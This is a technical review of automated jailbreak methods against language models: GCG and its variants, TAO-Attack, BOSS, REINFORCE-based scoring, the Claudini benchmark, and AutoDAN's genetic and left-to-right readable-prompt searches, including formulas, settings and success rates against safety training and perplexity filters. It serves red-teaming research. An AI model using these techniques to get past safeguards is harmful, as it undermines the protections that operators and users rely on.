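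How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Claudini* gave each method the same compute to make a model write ten random tokens. Averaged over five models, ADC's loss was 4.47, about the same as GCG's 4.43, while GBDA and PEZ were both around 11. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC reached 0.27 and GCG 1.78, but on Llama-2-7B GCG did better, at 4.15 against ADC's 6.63.

### Restarts and searching more broadly

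GCG refines a single suffix throughout its search, and an unlucky early swap can lead it to a suffix that no single swap can improve. The simplest remedy is to restart from other random tokens and keep the best result. ADC does this by default, running 16 searches in parallel. I-GCG instead finds a suffix for an easy request first, then starts every harder search from that suffix. *TAO-Attack* reports that I-GCG succeeded on every Llama 2 request when it started this way, but on only 68 per cent when all searches began from a fixed suffix.

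In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that several GCG-based searches ended on suffixes with substantially higher losses than others within reach. This can happen because GCG accepts the best new candidate even when it raises the loss. The average loss is also a doubtful guide when one suffix has to work on many requests, because an easy request can keep lowering the average long after the model has started to comply with it.

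Their framework, BOSS, splits the usual 500 steps into two stages. It runs ten separate searches of 30 steps each, then continues the search from four of the resulting suffixes for another 50 steps each. It chooses the final suffix from all 14, so it can still select one from a 30-step search if the longer searches produced worse suffixes.

BOSS first keeps the suffixes with nearly the best coverage, which is the share of training requests whose loss is below a cut-off. It then ranks them by a mix of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.9 on four riddle requests, and another has a loss of 0.9 on each. The first has the lower average, 0.8 against 0.9. But its average on the hardest two is 1.5, against 0.9 for the second, and with a cut-off of 1 it covers only three of the four requests, so BOSS may well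 choose the second.

With GCG as the underlying search, BOSS raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent, averaged over three runs. It reached 65.2 per cent when it used the new criteria only for the final choice and plain average loss for the four continuations. With the total fixed at 500 steps, results often peaked at around ten starting runs, probably because adding more leaves each run with too few steps.

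Xiao and colleagues' message also explicitly told the model to begin with the target, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of papers that rely on the suffix alone. They report that BOSS cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195 and credit its staged structure, but both searches take 500 steps, so the number of steps can't explain the saving. In a second set of results, with suffixes optimised on another model, the standard deviations are placeholders, according to the paper's caption.

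### A better loss than the opening words

A better search finds a lower loss, but this does not help if the loss measures the wrong thing. GCG's loss covers only the target, so a chatbot can write "Sure, here is a riddle about clocks" and then refuse, or add only a few general remarks about clocks.

I-GCG tries to prevent this with a more elaborate target, in which the model acknowledges that its answer is harmful. *TAO-Attack* argues that this makes the search harder, because such an admission is exactly what safety training discourages. It changes the loss instead, in two stages. The first stage makes the target likely and a refusal after the target unlikely:

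$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{input}) + \alpha \log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{input, target})$$

The attacker collects three refusals by sending the request with random suffixes, and the search penalizes them one at a time. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose suffix A gives the riddle target a probability of 0.5 and the refusal a probability of 0.4, while suffix B gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.01. GCG's loss is 0.69 for A and 0.80 for B, so GCG would keep A. In the first stage of TAO-Attack, the losses are 0.51 and −0.12, so TAO-Attack would keep B.

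Once the model writes the target, the search moves to the second stage. This has the same form, but in place of a stored refusal it penalises whatever the model has just written after the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{input}) + \beta \log p(\text{current continuation} \mid \text{input, target})$$

The attacker does not know in advance what a useful answer looks like, so the second loss can only push the model away from its current useless one. If refusals return for three steps in a row, the search goes back to the first stage. The second loss does not measure whether a continuation is good, so the attack still needs a judge to determine when to stop.

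TAO-Attack also changes how the search shortlists tokens, so that long sideways moves are no longer chosen for their length alone. It first keeps the tokens whose direction best matches the downhill gradient, then favours those with a larger estimated fall in the loss. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the move (1, 0) points exactly downhill and is kept, while (2, 5) is about 68 degrees off and is likely to be dropped.

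*TAO-Attack* tests the parts separately on Llama 2. The new shortlist raised the success rate from 55 to 65 per cent. Adding the first-stage loss raised it to 100 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 620 to 261. But the second comparison also removed I-GCG's elaborate target, so some of that improvement may come from no longer using a target that made the attack harder. Adding the second stage reduced the average only slightly further, to 243 steps.

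From the same fixed starting suffix, the full TAO-Attack method succeeded on 92 per cent of Llama 2 requests in an average of 305 steps, compared with 68 per cent and 604 steps for I-GCG. Each TAO-Attack step takes longer because the model has to write part of an answer. At the paper's timings of up to 7.1 seconds per step for TAO-Attack and 5.7 for I-GCG, the average search takes roughly 36 minutes instead of 57, which is a proportionally smaller saving than the reduction in steps.

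Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) give up the idea that one opening stands for success. They score whole answers, using a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The attacker lets the model write several answers $y$ to the current input $x$, and a judge gives each a reward $R(y)$. The quantity to increase is the average reward over all the answers the model might give, and its gradient is

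$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)]$$

The gradient favours changes that make highly rewarded answers more likely. If the riddle bot writes one refusal, one vague remark about clocks and one proper riddle, only the riddle earns a reward, whatever words it opens with. The search therefore uses answers the model itself tends to give and doesn't have to force a phrase the attacker happened to choose.

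If every answer fails, though, every reward is zero and the gradient vanishes. According to *Claudini*, the original method uses four kinds of answer, including the model's most likely one, a random sample and one that is already harmful. The harmful answer presumably keeps the gradient from vanishing before the model complies on its own. Scoring each candidate suffix against several answers also takes a lot of compute. *Claudini* used the ordinary loss to choose between candidates instead and needed about a quarter as many model runs per step.

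### Thirty-three methods with equal compute

Each of these papers reports an improvement over GCG, but they use different requests, judges and numbers of steps. *Claudini* compared 33 methods on the same task, with the same amount of computation for each. Every method had to find a 15-token suffix that made a model write ten random tokens, with no request in the input. Random tokens are harmless and have no meaning for a method to exploit, so the result shows how well the method searches.

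A standard tuning program then tried 100 settings for each of 25 methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the average loss over five models on targets not used in the tuning.

| Method | Default settings | After tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG (Jia and colleagues), multi-token update | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| Probe Sampling | 4.10 | not tuned |
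| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| TAO-Attack, shortlist rule only | 3.26 | 3.46 |

Tuned GCG matches TAO-Attack's shortlist rule and beats both MAC and Probe Sampling when those methods use their default settings. A paper that tunes its own method but runs GCG as published could therefore report a clear improvement that comes entirely from tuning. *Claudini* urges researchers to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. Tuning on one model can also hurt performance on another. ADC improved on Qwen, where it was tuned, but became much worse on Llama 2.

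In the main experiment in *Claudini*, an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to improve the methods. The agent could read the code and results of all 33 methods, then write and test a new one, and it repeated this about 100 times. The strongest existing method on Qwen combined a trick called LSGM with another group's variant of GCG, which *Claudini* also calls I-GCG. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a copy of its input. LSGM shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through the layer's own computation, so the part that passes through the copy counts for more.

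| Method on Qwen-2.5-7B | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best variant written by the agent | 0.12 | 0.26 |

If these losses are averages per target token, as their size suggests, the model assigned each training token a typical probability of about 2 per cent with the default method, 18 per cent after tuning and 89 per cent with the agent's variant. Held-out loss is higher than training loss in every row, but the agent's variant keeps most of its lead.

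That variant contains almost nothing new. It combines ADC with a mild form of LSGM and sums the losses of ADC's parallel searches instead of averaging them, which amounts to changing the step size. A second agent, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. Claude also tried its own ideas, such as randomly replacing tokens when a search stalled, but on Qwen these did worse than the best recombination. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12. So the library of earlier methods mattered a great deal, and nobody had yet combined them well.

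The agent's variant also worked outside this task. It made a model hardened against prompt injection print a harmless word in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned baseline succeeded in 82 per cent. In a separate experiment, agent-written methods beat the existing ones against a guard model that screens messages for safety. But on Llama 2, one of the models the agent had used during development, its best variant had a held-out loss of 4.49, worse than GCG's 4.15 at default settings.

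The ranking also doesn't show which loss an attacker should use. To make the comparison fair, *Claudini* removed TAO-Attack's two-stage loss and replaced the judge in the REINFORCE method with a count of matching tokens. The REINFORCE method then ranked near the bottom, which is expected when the model almost never produces a random target by chance and the reward gives the search little direction.

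## Evolving readable prompts with AutoDAN

The loss used by GCG and its successors does not reward readable text. AutoDAN (Liu) applies the same token-forcing loss to whole prompts in ordinary English, using a genetic algorithm to evolve a handwritten jailbreak prompt. The name stands for automatically generating prompts like those in the DAN series.

Liu and colleagues consider gradients a poor guide to choosing words in a readable prompt, so they chose a genetic algorithm, which needs only a score for each finished candidate. The algorithm would take far too long to reach a coherent paragraph from random text, so they started from a prompt that already worked on some models and tried to stay close to it.

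The attacker needs grey-box access, because the score is the probability of a target that the model might never write on its own. Later papers label the method inconsistently. *CRaFT* (2026), which uses AutoDAN as a baseline, calls it grey-box, *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) calls it white-box, and *ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it black-box. The black-box label is wrong, because an attacker can't compute the score from the text of the answers alone.

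### From one prompt to a population

The search begins with a single handwritten prompt, the prototype. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to revise it repeatedly while keeping the length the same. This gives a population of paraphrases that differ in wording and sentence structure but follow the same logic.

Each member of the population, combined with the request, gets a fitness score, which is the negative of the token-forcing loss:

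$$S_J = -\mathcal{L}_J = \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt } J,\ \text{request})$$

A higher fitness is better, and the maximum is zero. In the earlier riddle example, the target had a probability of 0.08 and a loss of 2.53, so the prompt's fitness would be −2.53.

Liu and colleagues describe two versions of the algorithm. The plain version, AutoDAN-GA, treats each prompt as a sequence of sentences and recombines them. The hierarchical version, AutoDAN-HGA, also searches over the words inside the sentences.

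### Recombining sentences

In each paragraph-level round, the best tenth of the prompts, the elites, go into the next round unchanged. A random draw chooses parents for the remaining places, with a softmax giving fitter prompts a better chance:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose three prompts have fitness −1, −2 and −3. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 0.553, gives selection probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weakest prompt still has a chance of being selected, which keeps some variety in the population.

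Because fitness is the logarithm of the target's probability, the exponential turns it back into that probability. If one prompt makes the target twice as likely as another, it is also twice as likely to become a parent. A prompt whose fitness is higher by 5 is about 150 times as likely to be drawn, so copies of one prompt can quickly take over the population.

The algorithm then pairs up the parents. With probability 0.5, a pair exchanges sentences; otherwise both prompts stay unchanged. To exchange sentences, the algorithm picks up to five random breakpoints and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap each resulting stretch of text. Suppose prompt A has sentences A1 to A6, prompt B has B1 to B6, and the breakpoints fall after the second and fourth sentences. If only the middle stretch is swapped, the offspring are A1 A2 B3 B4 A5 A6 and B1 B2 A3 A4 B5 B6.

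AutoDAN can exchange sentences between two prompts because both descend from the same prototype, so the third sentence of one probably serves much the same purpose as the third sentence of the other. Exchanging sentences between unrelated texts would mostly produce nonsense.

Finally, each offspring has a 1 per cent chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites it as it did the prototype. This introduces sentences that recombination could not produce, since recombination only rearranges those already in the population.

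### Exchanging words

The plain algorithm tends to get stuck. In a plot by Liu and colleagues, its loss levels off while the hierarchical version's keeps falling. For every paragraph-level round, the hierarchical version runs five sentence-level rounds, in which it looks for words that occur in successful prompts.

The algorithm scores each word, except common words and proper nouns, by averaging the fitness of all the prompts that contain it. It then averages this result with the word's score from the previous round, a step Liu and colleagues call momentum. If "tale" appears in two prompts with fitness −1 and −3, its average in this round is −2. If its previous score was −1, its new score is −1.5. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring words and uses them to replace near-synonyms in other prompts, so "tale" might replace "story".

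This is a crude way to assign credit. A word that occurs only in the best prompt gets that prompt's full score even if it contributes nothing. GCG's gradient is unreliable too, but it estimates each token's effect at its own position. Averaging over many prompts helps AutoDAN only if a word appears in enough prompts that otherwise differ.

The printed replacement rule also mishandles negative scores. It accepts a synonym with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all the listed synonyms' scores. But fitness is never positive, so two synonyms with scores of −1 and −3 would get probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, which favours the worse one. The program that produced the results presumably handles this differently. Even under the printed rule, the damage would be limited, because every candidate is already on the list of high-scoring words.

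Word replacement can change every prompt in the population, including the best. The protection for elites applies only to the paragraph-level rounds.

### When the search stops

The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the opening words of the model's answer contain no phrase from a list of refusal signals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It then returns the prompt with the highest fitness. Fitness guides the search, but the early stopping test doesn't use it, so the search may end well before the target string has become the most likely answer.

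The list also contains words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a full answer that mentions the activity is illegal counts as a refusal if the word falls within the checked text. An off-topic answer counts as a success.

### Results on three open chatbots

Liu and colleagues tested the method on all 520 AdvBench requests, running a separate search for each. They used GCG as the baseline, with 1,000 steps and the same early stopping. They also put the handwritten DAN prompt, unchanged, in front of every request.

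They report two success rates. The keyword rate counts answers that contain no phrase from the refusal list. For the other, called Recheck, GPT-4 decides whether the answer essentially responds to the request. They compared GPT-4 with a majority vote of five people on 50 of Llama 2's answers to GCG attacks. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 45 answers. It counted the other five as successes and the people did not, giving totals of 12 and seven, so Recheck may be somewhat generous.

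The table gives success rates in per cent, along with the perplexity of the attack texts according to GPT-2.

| Model | Method | Keyword rate | Recheck rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Handwritten DAN | 34.2 | 33.8 | 23 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 97.1 | 87.5 | 1,532 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN, plain | 97.3 | 95.0 | 37 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN, hierarchical | 97.7 | 91.7 | 46 |
| Guanaco-7B | Handwritten DAN | 36.2 | 35.4 | 23 |
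| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 98.1 | 97.5 | 459 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN, plain | 98.3 | 94.6 | 39 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN, hierarchical | 98.5 | 93.7 | 39 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Handwritten DAN | 2.3 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 45.4 | 43.1 | 1,028 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoDAN, plain | 56.2 | 58.5 | 40 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoDAN, hierarchical | 60.8 | 65.6 | 54 |

The difference is by far the clearest in perplexity. On Llama 2, the hierarchical version's prompts score about 54 and GCG's texts about 1,028, and the gap is also more than tenfold on the other two models. Evolution makes the prompts somewhat less natural than the prototype, which scores 23, and the hierarchical version's word replacements usually raise the score further. A perplexity filter still has little basis for flagging the evolved prompts, because they look much more like handwritten text than like GCG's strings.

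The methods' success rates differ clearly only on Llama 2. On Vicuna and Guanaco, GCG and both versions of AutoDAN have keyword rates of at least 97 per cent, so there is almost no room for improvement. Under Recheck, GCG scores higher than AutoDAN on Guanaco and lower on Vicuna.

On Llama 2, the hierarchical version of AutoDAN beats GCG by 15 points on the keyword test and 22 on Recheck. AutoDAN's success rate is also higher on Recheck than on the keyword test, which seems odd at first because Recheck uses GPT-4, supposedly the stricter judge. Liu and colleagues observed that models sometimes answer a request and then add a disclaimer, which the keyword test counts as a refusal. This would explain at least part of the difference.

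### The handwritten start, the rewriting and the hierarchy

Liu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by starting with a reduced version and adding one part at a time. The times are averages per request on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Version, on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Keyword rate | Recheck rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN, no search | 2.3 | 3.5 | – |
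| GCG | 45.4 | 43.1 | 922 |
| Plain algorithm, generic starting prompt, simple word replacement | 27.3 | 28.1 | 838 |
| + DAN as the starting prompt | 41.5 | 42.1 | 767 |
| + rewriting by GPT-4 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 723 |
| + hierarchy | 60.8 | 65.6 | 715 |

The keyword rate rises by 33.5 points from the reduced version to the full one. The DAN prompt adds 14.2 points, rewriting adds 14.6 and the hierarchy adds 4.6. These contributions may depend on the order in which the parts were added, and nobody tested another order.

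The 14.2 points probably understate how much AutoDAN depends on human writing, because the reduced version started from another prompt of similar length, which told the model to act as an assistant that responds to every query. The comparison shows that a well-known jailbreak prompt is a better start than a generic one, but not what the algorithm could do without a suitable starting prompt. Still, the DAN prompt alone succeeds on only 2.3 per cent of requests, so most of the final success rate depends on changing it.

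Rewriting helps create the starting population and the later mutations. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, a full 100-round run of the plain algorithm would produce nearly one later rewrite for every prompt in the population. In the hierarchical version, only about one round in six is at paragraph level, so there would be about 15 later rewrites for every 100 prompts. Searches that succeed early produce fewer.

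Liu and colleagues tested the starting population separately in a smaller experiment on 100 requests. When GPT-4 produced it, the plain algorithm's keyword rate on Llama 2 was 51 per cent. When the program instead gave each word of the prototype a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with a dictionary synonym, the rate was 33 per cent. They found GPT-4's versions more fluent and sensible. The 18-point difference is about as large as the whole gain from rewriting in the ablation, so most of that gain may well come from a varied and coherent starting population.

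The evidence is weakest for the hierarchy, the source of the method's technical novelty. With 520 requests, its 4.6-point gain in the keyword rate is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Its 7.1-point gain under Recheck is more convincing, at about 2.4 standard errors. But on Vicuna the hierarchical version's Recheck rate is 3.3 points lower than the plain version's, and on Guanaco it is also slightly lower.

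AutoDAN takes about 12 minutes per request, compared with 15 for GCG, a saving of 22 per cent. At that rate, AutoDAN would take one processor more than four days to work through 520 requests. Both programs stop as soon as they succeed, so a method that succeeds more often also has a lower average time. Early stopping also explains why each addition to AutoDAN made it faster, even though rewriting and word replacement require extra work. These times don't measure the cost of using GPT-4.

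### How much does the fitness score guide the search?

A genetic algorithm can succeed because selection steadily improves the population, or because it tries so many variants that one happens to work. Liu and colleagues' plot of falling loss supports the first explanation, but two later experiments give reason to doubt that the fitness score accounts for most of AutoDAN's success.

Lin and colleagues replaced the loss in both GCG and AutoDAN with an objective that rewards making the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt resemble that of a harmless one. If a search follows its objective, a better objective should improve its results. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate rose from 41 to 69 per cent, but AutoDAN's rose only from 13 to 15 per cent, under a stricter judge than either of Liu and colleagues' measures. Lin and colleagues also found that the value of AutoDAN's objective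 moved erratically during the search, while GCG's fell smoothly, and concluded that AutoDAN relies heavily on random search.

In the other experiment, *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) adapted AutoDAN to the harder task of making the model write a given string word for word. The fitness score measures exactly this, so an effective search should do well. On Vicuna-7B, the plain algorithm succeeded with 1 of 574 strings and the hierarchical one with none, although the attack texts could use about 70 tokens. Hayase and colleagues' own method, which changes single tokens, reached 79 per cent with 20 tokens when guided by a copy of the same model. The comparison favours their method, because they allowed it up to 500 steps and ran AutoDAN at its default settings, which correspond to roughly 128 of those steps. Even so, AutoDAN would have to improve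 enormously with a larger budget to close the gap.

So AutoDAN succeeds on almost every request to Vicuna even though it can't force a particular answer. This makes sense if its prompts work mainly through their meaning. A readable prompt that sets up a role can make many different compliant answers more likely, and the attack needs only one of them. The probability of the target string is then a rough sign that the model is likely to comply, and raising it further may not matter much.

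The ablation can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of trying many good paraphrases. A useful control would have been to generate the same number of GPT-4 rewrites, try them in random order and stop at the first success.

### Checking the advertised margins

Liu and colleagues claim that AutoDAN beats GCG by about 8 per cent, the handwritten DAN prompt by about 250 per cent, and "the baseline" by 60 per cent in attack strength. All three margins roughly match figures in their tables, but each needs some explanation.

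Averaged over the three models, the hierarchical version of AutoDAN has a keyword rate of 85.6 per cent and GCG has 80.2, a lead of 5.4 points. Under Recheck the averages are 83.7 and 76.0, a lead of 7.6 points, which is probably the source of the 8 per cent figure. Nearly all of the Recheck lead comes from Llama 2, because AutoDAN's advantage on Vicuna and its disadvantage on Guanaco almost cancel out.

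The handwritten prompt averages 24.2 per cent, and the evolved prompts' average of 85.6 per cent is about 250 per cent higher. This compares one prompt, used unchanged on 520 requests, with 520 prompts that each had their own search. It fairly measures what the search adds for an attacker willing to run it for every request, but it doesn't mean that the evolved prompts are three and a half times as good as general-purpose jailbreaks.

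AutoDAN's 60 per cent advantage over GCG applies only when a perplexity filter screens the messages. The filter reduces GCG's average success rate to 26.6 per cent and leaves AutoDAN's unchanged, which widens the gap to 59 percentage points. As a measure of general attack strength, the 60 per cent figure overstates AutoDAN's advantage by a factor of about ten.

AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama 2 also depends on the set-up. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 56 per cent of single requests, compared with 45 per cent in Liu and colleagues' run. The two teams used different numbers of requests and judged success differently, but the higher figure would shrink AutoDAN's lead in the keyword rate to about five points.

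More importantly, Llama 2 ran without a system prompt. Operators often use one to tell the model to behave safely, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic algorithm does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust system prompt. They compare the problem to a vanishing gradient, where training stalls because no change seems to make a difference. If a strict system prompt leaves three candidates with fitness −20.0, −20.1 and −20.2, for example, their selection probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The draw barely favors the best candidate, so the population has little to improve on.

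Liu and colleagues respond to this limitation by citing benchmarks on which AutoDAN does well against most current models. One of them, *HarmBench* (2024), compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no attack worked well on every model. It also found GCG the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. Liu and colleagues had found AutoDAN more effective than GCG on Llama 2, the only model in their tests where the two attacks' results clearly differed. AutoDAN's success on weakly trained chatbots is therefore well supported, but its lead over GCG on Llama 2 may not hold outside Liu and colleagues' test conditions.

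### Later versions of the genetic approach

Researchers have kept the basic scheme and changed the starting prompts, the mutations or the score. ForgeDAN, the method of Cheng and colleagues, changes the mutations and the score. It uses eleven kinds of mutation, from altered characters and synonyms to restructured sentences, and discards any variant that differs too much in meaning from the original prompt.

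ForgeDAN's fitness score is the cosine similarity between the model's answer and a reference answer, after a text encoder, RoBERTa, turns both into vectors. Two answers with the same meaning can therefore score well even if they share few words, and the attacker needs only the text of the model's answer. However, a refusal can also score well if it is on the same topic as the reference answer, as "I won't tell you a riddle about clocks" might when compared with a riddle about clocks. ForgeDAN therefore uses two classifiers to decide whether an attack has succeeded, one for whether the model complied and one for whether the content is harmful.

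By default, ForgeDAN runs five rounds of ten prompts, so it scores at most 50 answers per request. In each round, the published algorithm keeps the two best prompts unchanged and mutates the other eight. It doesn't recombine prompts, and as printed it never derives new prompts from the two best, so it looks rather like repeated random variation with a filter.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report that ForgeDAN succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Gemma-2-9B and 88 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 11 and 27 per cent for the hierarchical AutoDAN. These baselines are hard to believe. The unmodified DAN prompt did better than AutoDAN on both models, at 24 and 41 per cent, and a search that starts from DAN and keeps its best prompts should rarely end up so far behind. GCG reached only 2 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, whereas *Beyond Suffixes* reports about 45 per cent for the instruction-tuned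 version. Cheng and colleagues may have given both methods less access to the models than they need, especially since they describe AutoDAN as black-box. The figures for ForgeDAN could still be right, but its margins over AutoDAN and GCG are very weak evidence that it improves on them.

Other groups start from different texts. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) takes 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, has GPT-4o remove the names and background details, and evolves the personas. The descriptions were not written as jailbreak prompts, so this approach depends less on prompts users have already shared online. *TASO* (2025) keeps a readable template but optimises a suffix along with it, combining the two kinds of search. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) applies recombination and mutation to suffixes alone and needs only black-box access.

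*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) uses a genetic search for defence, to produce personas for training a model to stay safe whatever role a prompt assigns to it. A language model also recombines the prompts, merging two into a new one of about the same length instead of exchanging sentences between them. This should avoid the abrupt joins that exchanging sentences can leave. Mutation rewrites, expands or shortens a prompt. Because prompts can grow or shrink over repeated rounds, the program shortens any over 100 words and expands any under 20.

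The original algorithm also remains in use as a baseline. *CRaFT* ran it in 2026 for 100 steps with a population of 16, using the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct for rewriting instead of GPT-4. At that population size, a 1 per cent mutation rate gives about one rewrite every seven paragraph-level rounds, so nearly all the variety must come from the starting prompts. Results reported as "AutoDAN" can therefore differ a good deal depending on the population size and the rewriting model.

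Some later methods share the AutoDAN name but work quite differently. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), an attacking model explores and combines its own strategies. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) builds on that system.

In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) adapted the genetic algorithm from jailbreaking to misleading an AI system that analyses compiled programs. They note that AutoDAN runs on a single graphics processor, so with 80 gigabytes of memory it is limited to models of about eight billion parameters. The three chatbots in Liu and colleagues' main tests each have seven billion parameters.

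## Writing a readable suffix one token at a time

AutoDAN (Liu) needs a handwritten prompt to start from. AutoDAN (Zhu) starts with an empty suffix and builds it from left to right, choosing tokens that read naturally and make the target string more likely. This method requires white-box access.

### Why single swaps spoil a sentence

The obvious way to make GCG's suffixes readable is to add a penalty for high perplexity (unlikely text) to the exact score. The search still swaps one token at a time in a string of fixed length. Zhu and colleagues used this version, which they call GCG-reg, as a baseline. It lowers perplexity, but the suffixes they print from it are still gibberish.

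One reason is that each word has to fit the words around it. Suppose a suffix reads "as a short poem", and "as an old poem" would work better. The change takes two swaps, and the penalty counts against both possible intermediate steps, "as an short poem" and "as a old poem". Early words cause the most trouble, because changing one can alter the meaning of everything after it. Changing one pixel in an image, by contrast, doesn't change the scene.

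GCG-reg also shortlists tokens by gradient alone, so few of them fit the sentence. It applies its penalty only when it picks the winner from that shortlist. When Zhu and colleagues stopped using readability to choose their own method's shortlist, the perplexity of its suffixes rose above 100, even though the exact score still rewarded readable text.

### Two loops

Writing from left to right avoids the first problem, because the text before the new token is already final and nothing comes after it yet. The model's next-token probabilities then show which tokens would read naturally. But the search can't go back and change an earlier token that turns out badly.

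The outer loop puts a random token at the end of the suffix, has the inner loop improve it, fixes the result in place and moves on to the next position. The inner loop follows GCG's pattern of shortlisting candidates by gradient and then checking them exactly, but it considers readability both times. It shortlists the 512 tokens $v$ with the highest values of

$$w_1\,\big[\nabla_{\mathbf{e}}\log p(\text{target})\big]_v + \log p(v \mid \text{request, suffix so far})$$

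The first term uses the gradient to estimate how much $v$ would help the attack, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the one-hot vector at the new position. The second is the model's log-probability for $v$ as the next token. The weight $w_1$ sets how much the attack counts compared with readability.

The inner loop then runs the model on every shortlisted token and computes an exact score:

$$w_2\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{request, suffix so far}, v) + \log p(v \mid \text{request, suffix so far})$$

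Here $w_2$ plays the same role as $w_1$. Zhu and colleagues set $w_1$ to 3 and $w_2$ to 100. The two differ so much because a gradient and an exact log-probability are on different scales.

The inner loop draws a token at random, using a softmax that favours higher scores, so repeated runs produce different suffixes. It then computes a new gradient at the chosen token and repeats until some token has ranked first twice. Each suffix token takes about four rounds, or roughly 2,000 exact scores.

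### Why the attack term matters more at some words than others

The choice of next token is freer at some positions than at others, and entropy measures how free it is. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token takes nearly all of it. The method needs no special rule for the two cases because adding logarithms already treats them differently.

Suppose the request is for a riddle about clocks and the suffix so far is "in". The model gives "a" a probability of 0.25, "verse" 0.20 and "rhyme" 0.15. Suppose also that "rhyme" raises the log-probability of the target by 0.02 more than the other two do. With $w_2 = 100$, this adds 2 to its score, which has the same effect as multiplying its probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If these are the only candidates, the chance of drawing "rhyme" rises from 25 to 71 per cent.

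Now suppose the suffix reads "in the blink of an". The model gives "eye" a probability of 0.999 and "owl" 0.0001, and "owl" has the same attack advantage of 0.02. Multiplying 0.0001 by 7.4 gives only 0.00074, so the draw still picks "eye" more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues plot a real case of each kind. Adding the attack term replaced four of the five top-ranked tokens in the case where many continuations were plausible, but only one in the case where few were.

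This keeps the text readable only when gains in the target's probability are small. If "owl" raised the target's log-probability by 0.1, that would in effect multiply the probability of "owl" by about 22,000, enough to overtake "eye". Values of $w_2$ between 50 and 100 worked well, while very small ones rarely produced a jailbreak and very large ones produced unreadable text.

### Success, perplexity and unseen requests

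Zhu and colleagues tested their method on three open chatbots from 2023. They optimised one suffix on either one or 25 AdvBench requests, then tried it on 25 others. The table gives the percentage of these unseen requests on which the suffix succeeded, averaged over five runs. Any answer that didn't open with a refusal phrase counted as a success.

| Model | Method | Optimised on 25 requests | Optimised on one request | Suffix perplexity |
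|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 96.4 | 44.0 | 287,884 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG-reg | 86.9 | 34.4 | 1,143 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 88.0 | 77.6 | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 96.0 | 57.6 | 615,979 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG-reg | 87.2 | 70.4 | 287 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 89.3 | 69.3 | 42 |
| Pythia-12B | GCG | 100.0 | 88.7 | 8,603 |
| Pythia-12B | GCG-reg | 94.0 | 58.0 | 484 |
| Pythia-12B | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 95.5 | 82.0 | 63 |

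AutoDAN (Zhu)'s suffixes have perplexities below 126, the median for ordinary user prompts. These perplexities can't be compared with those in Liu and colleagues' tests, because Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix and used a different model, Vicuna-13B. When optimized on 25 requests, the readable suffixes worked somewhat less often than GCG's and about as often as GCG-reg's.

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the results from training on a single request, where they argue that readable suffixes generalise better. On Vicuna, AutoDAN (Zhu) scored 78 per cent, against 44 for GCG. But on Guanaco it did no better than GCG-reg, whose text is much less readable. The Pythia results mean little, because Pythia complied with 84 per cent of the requests without any suffix.

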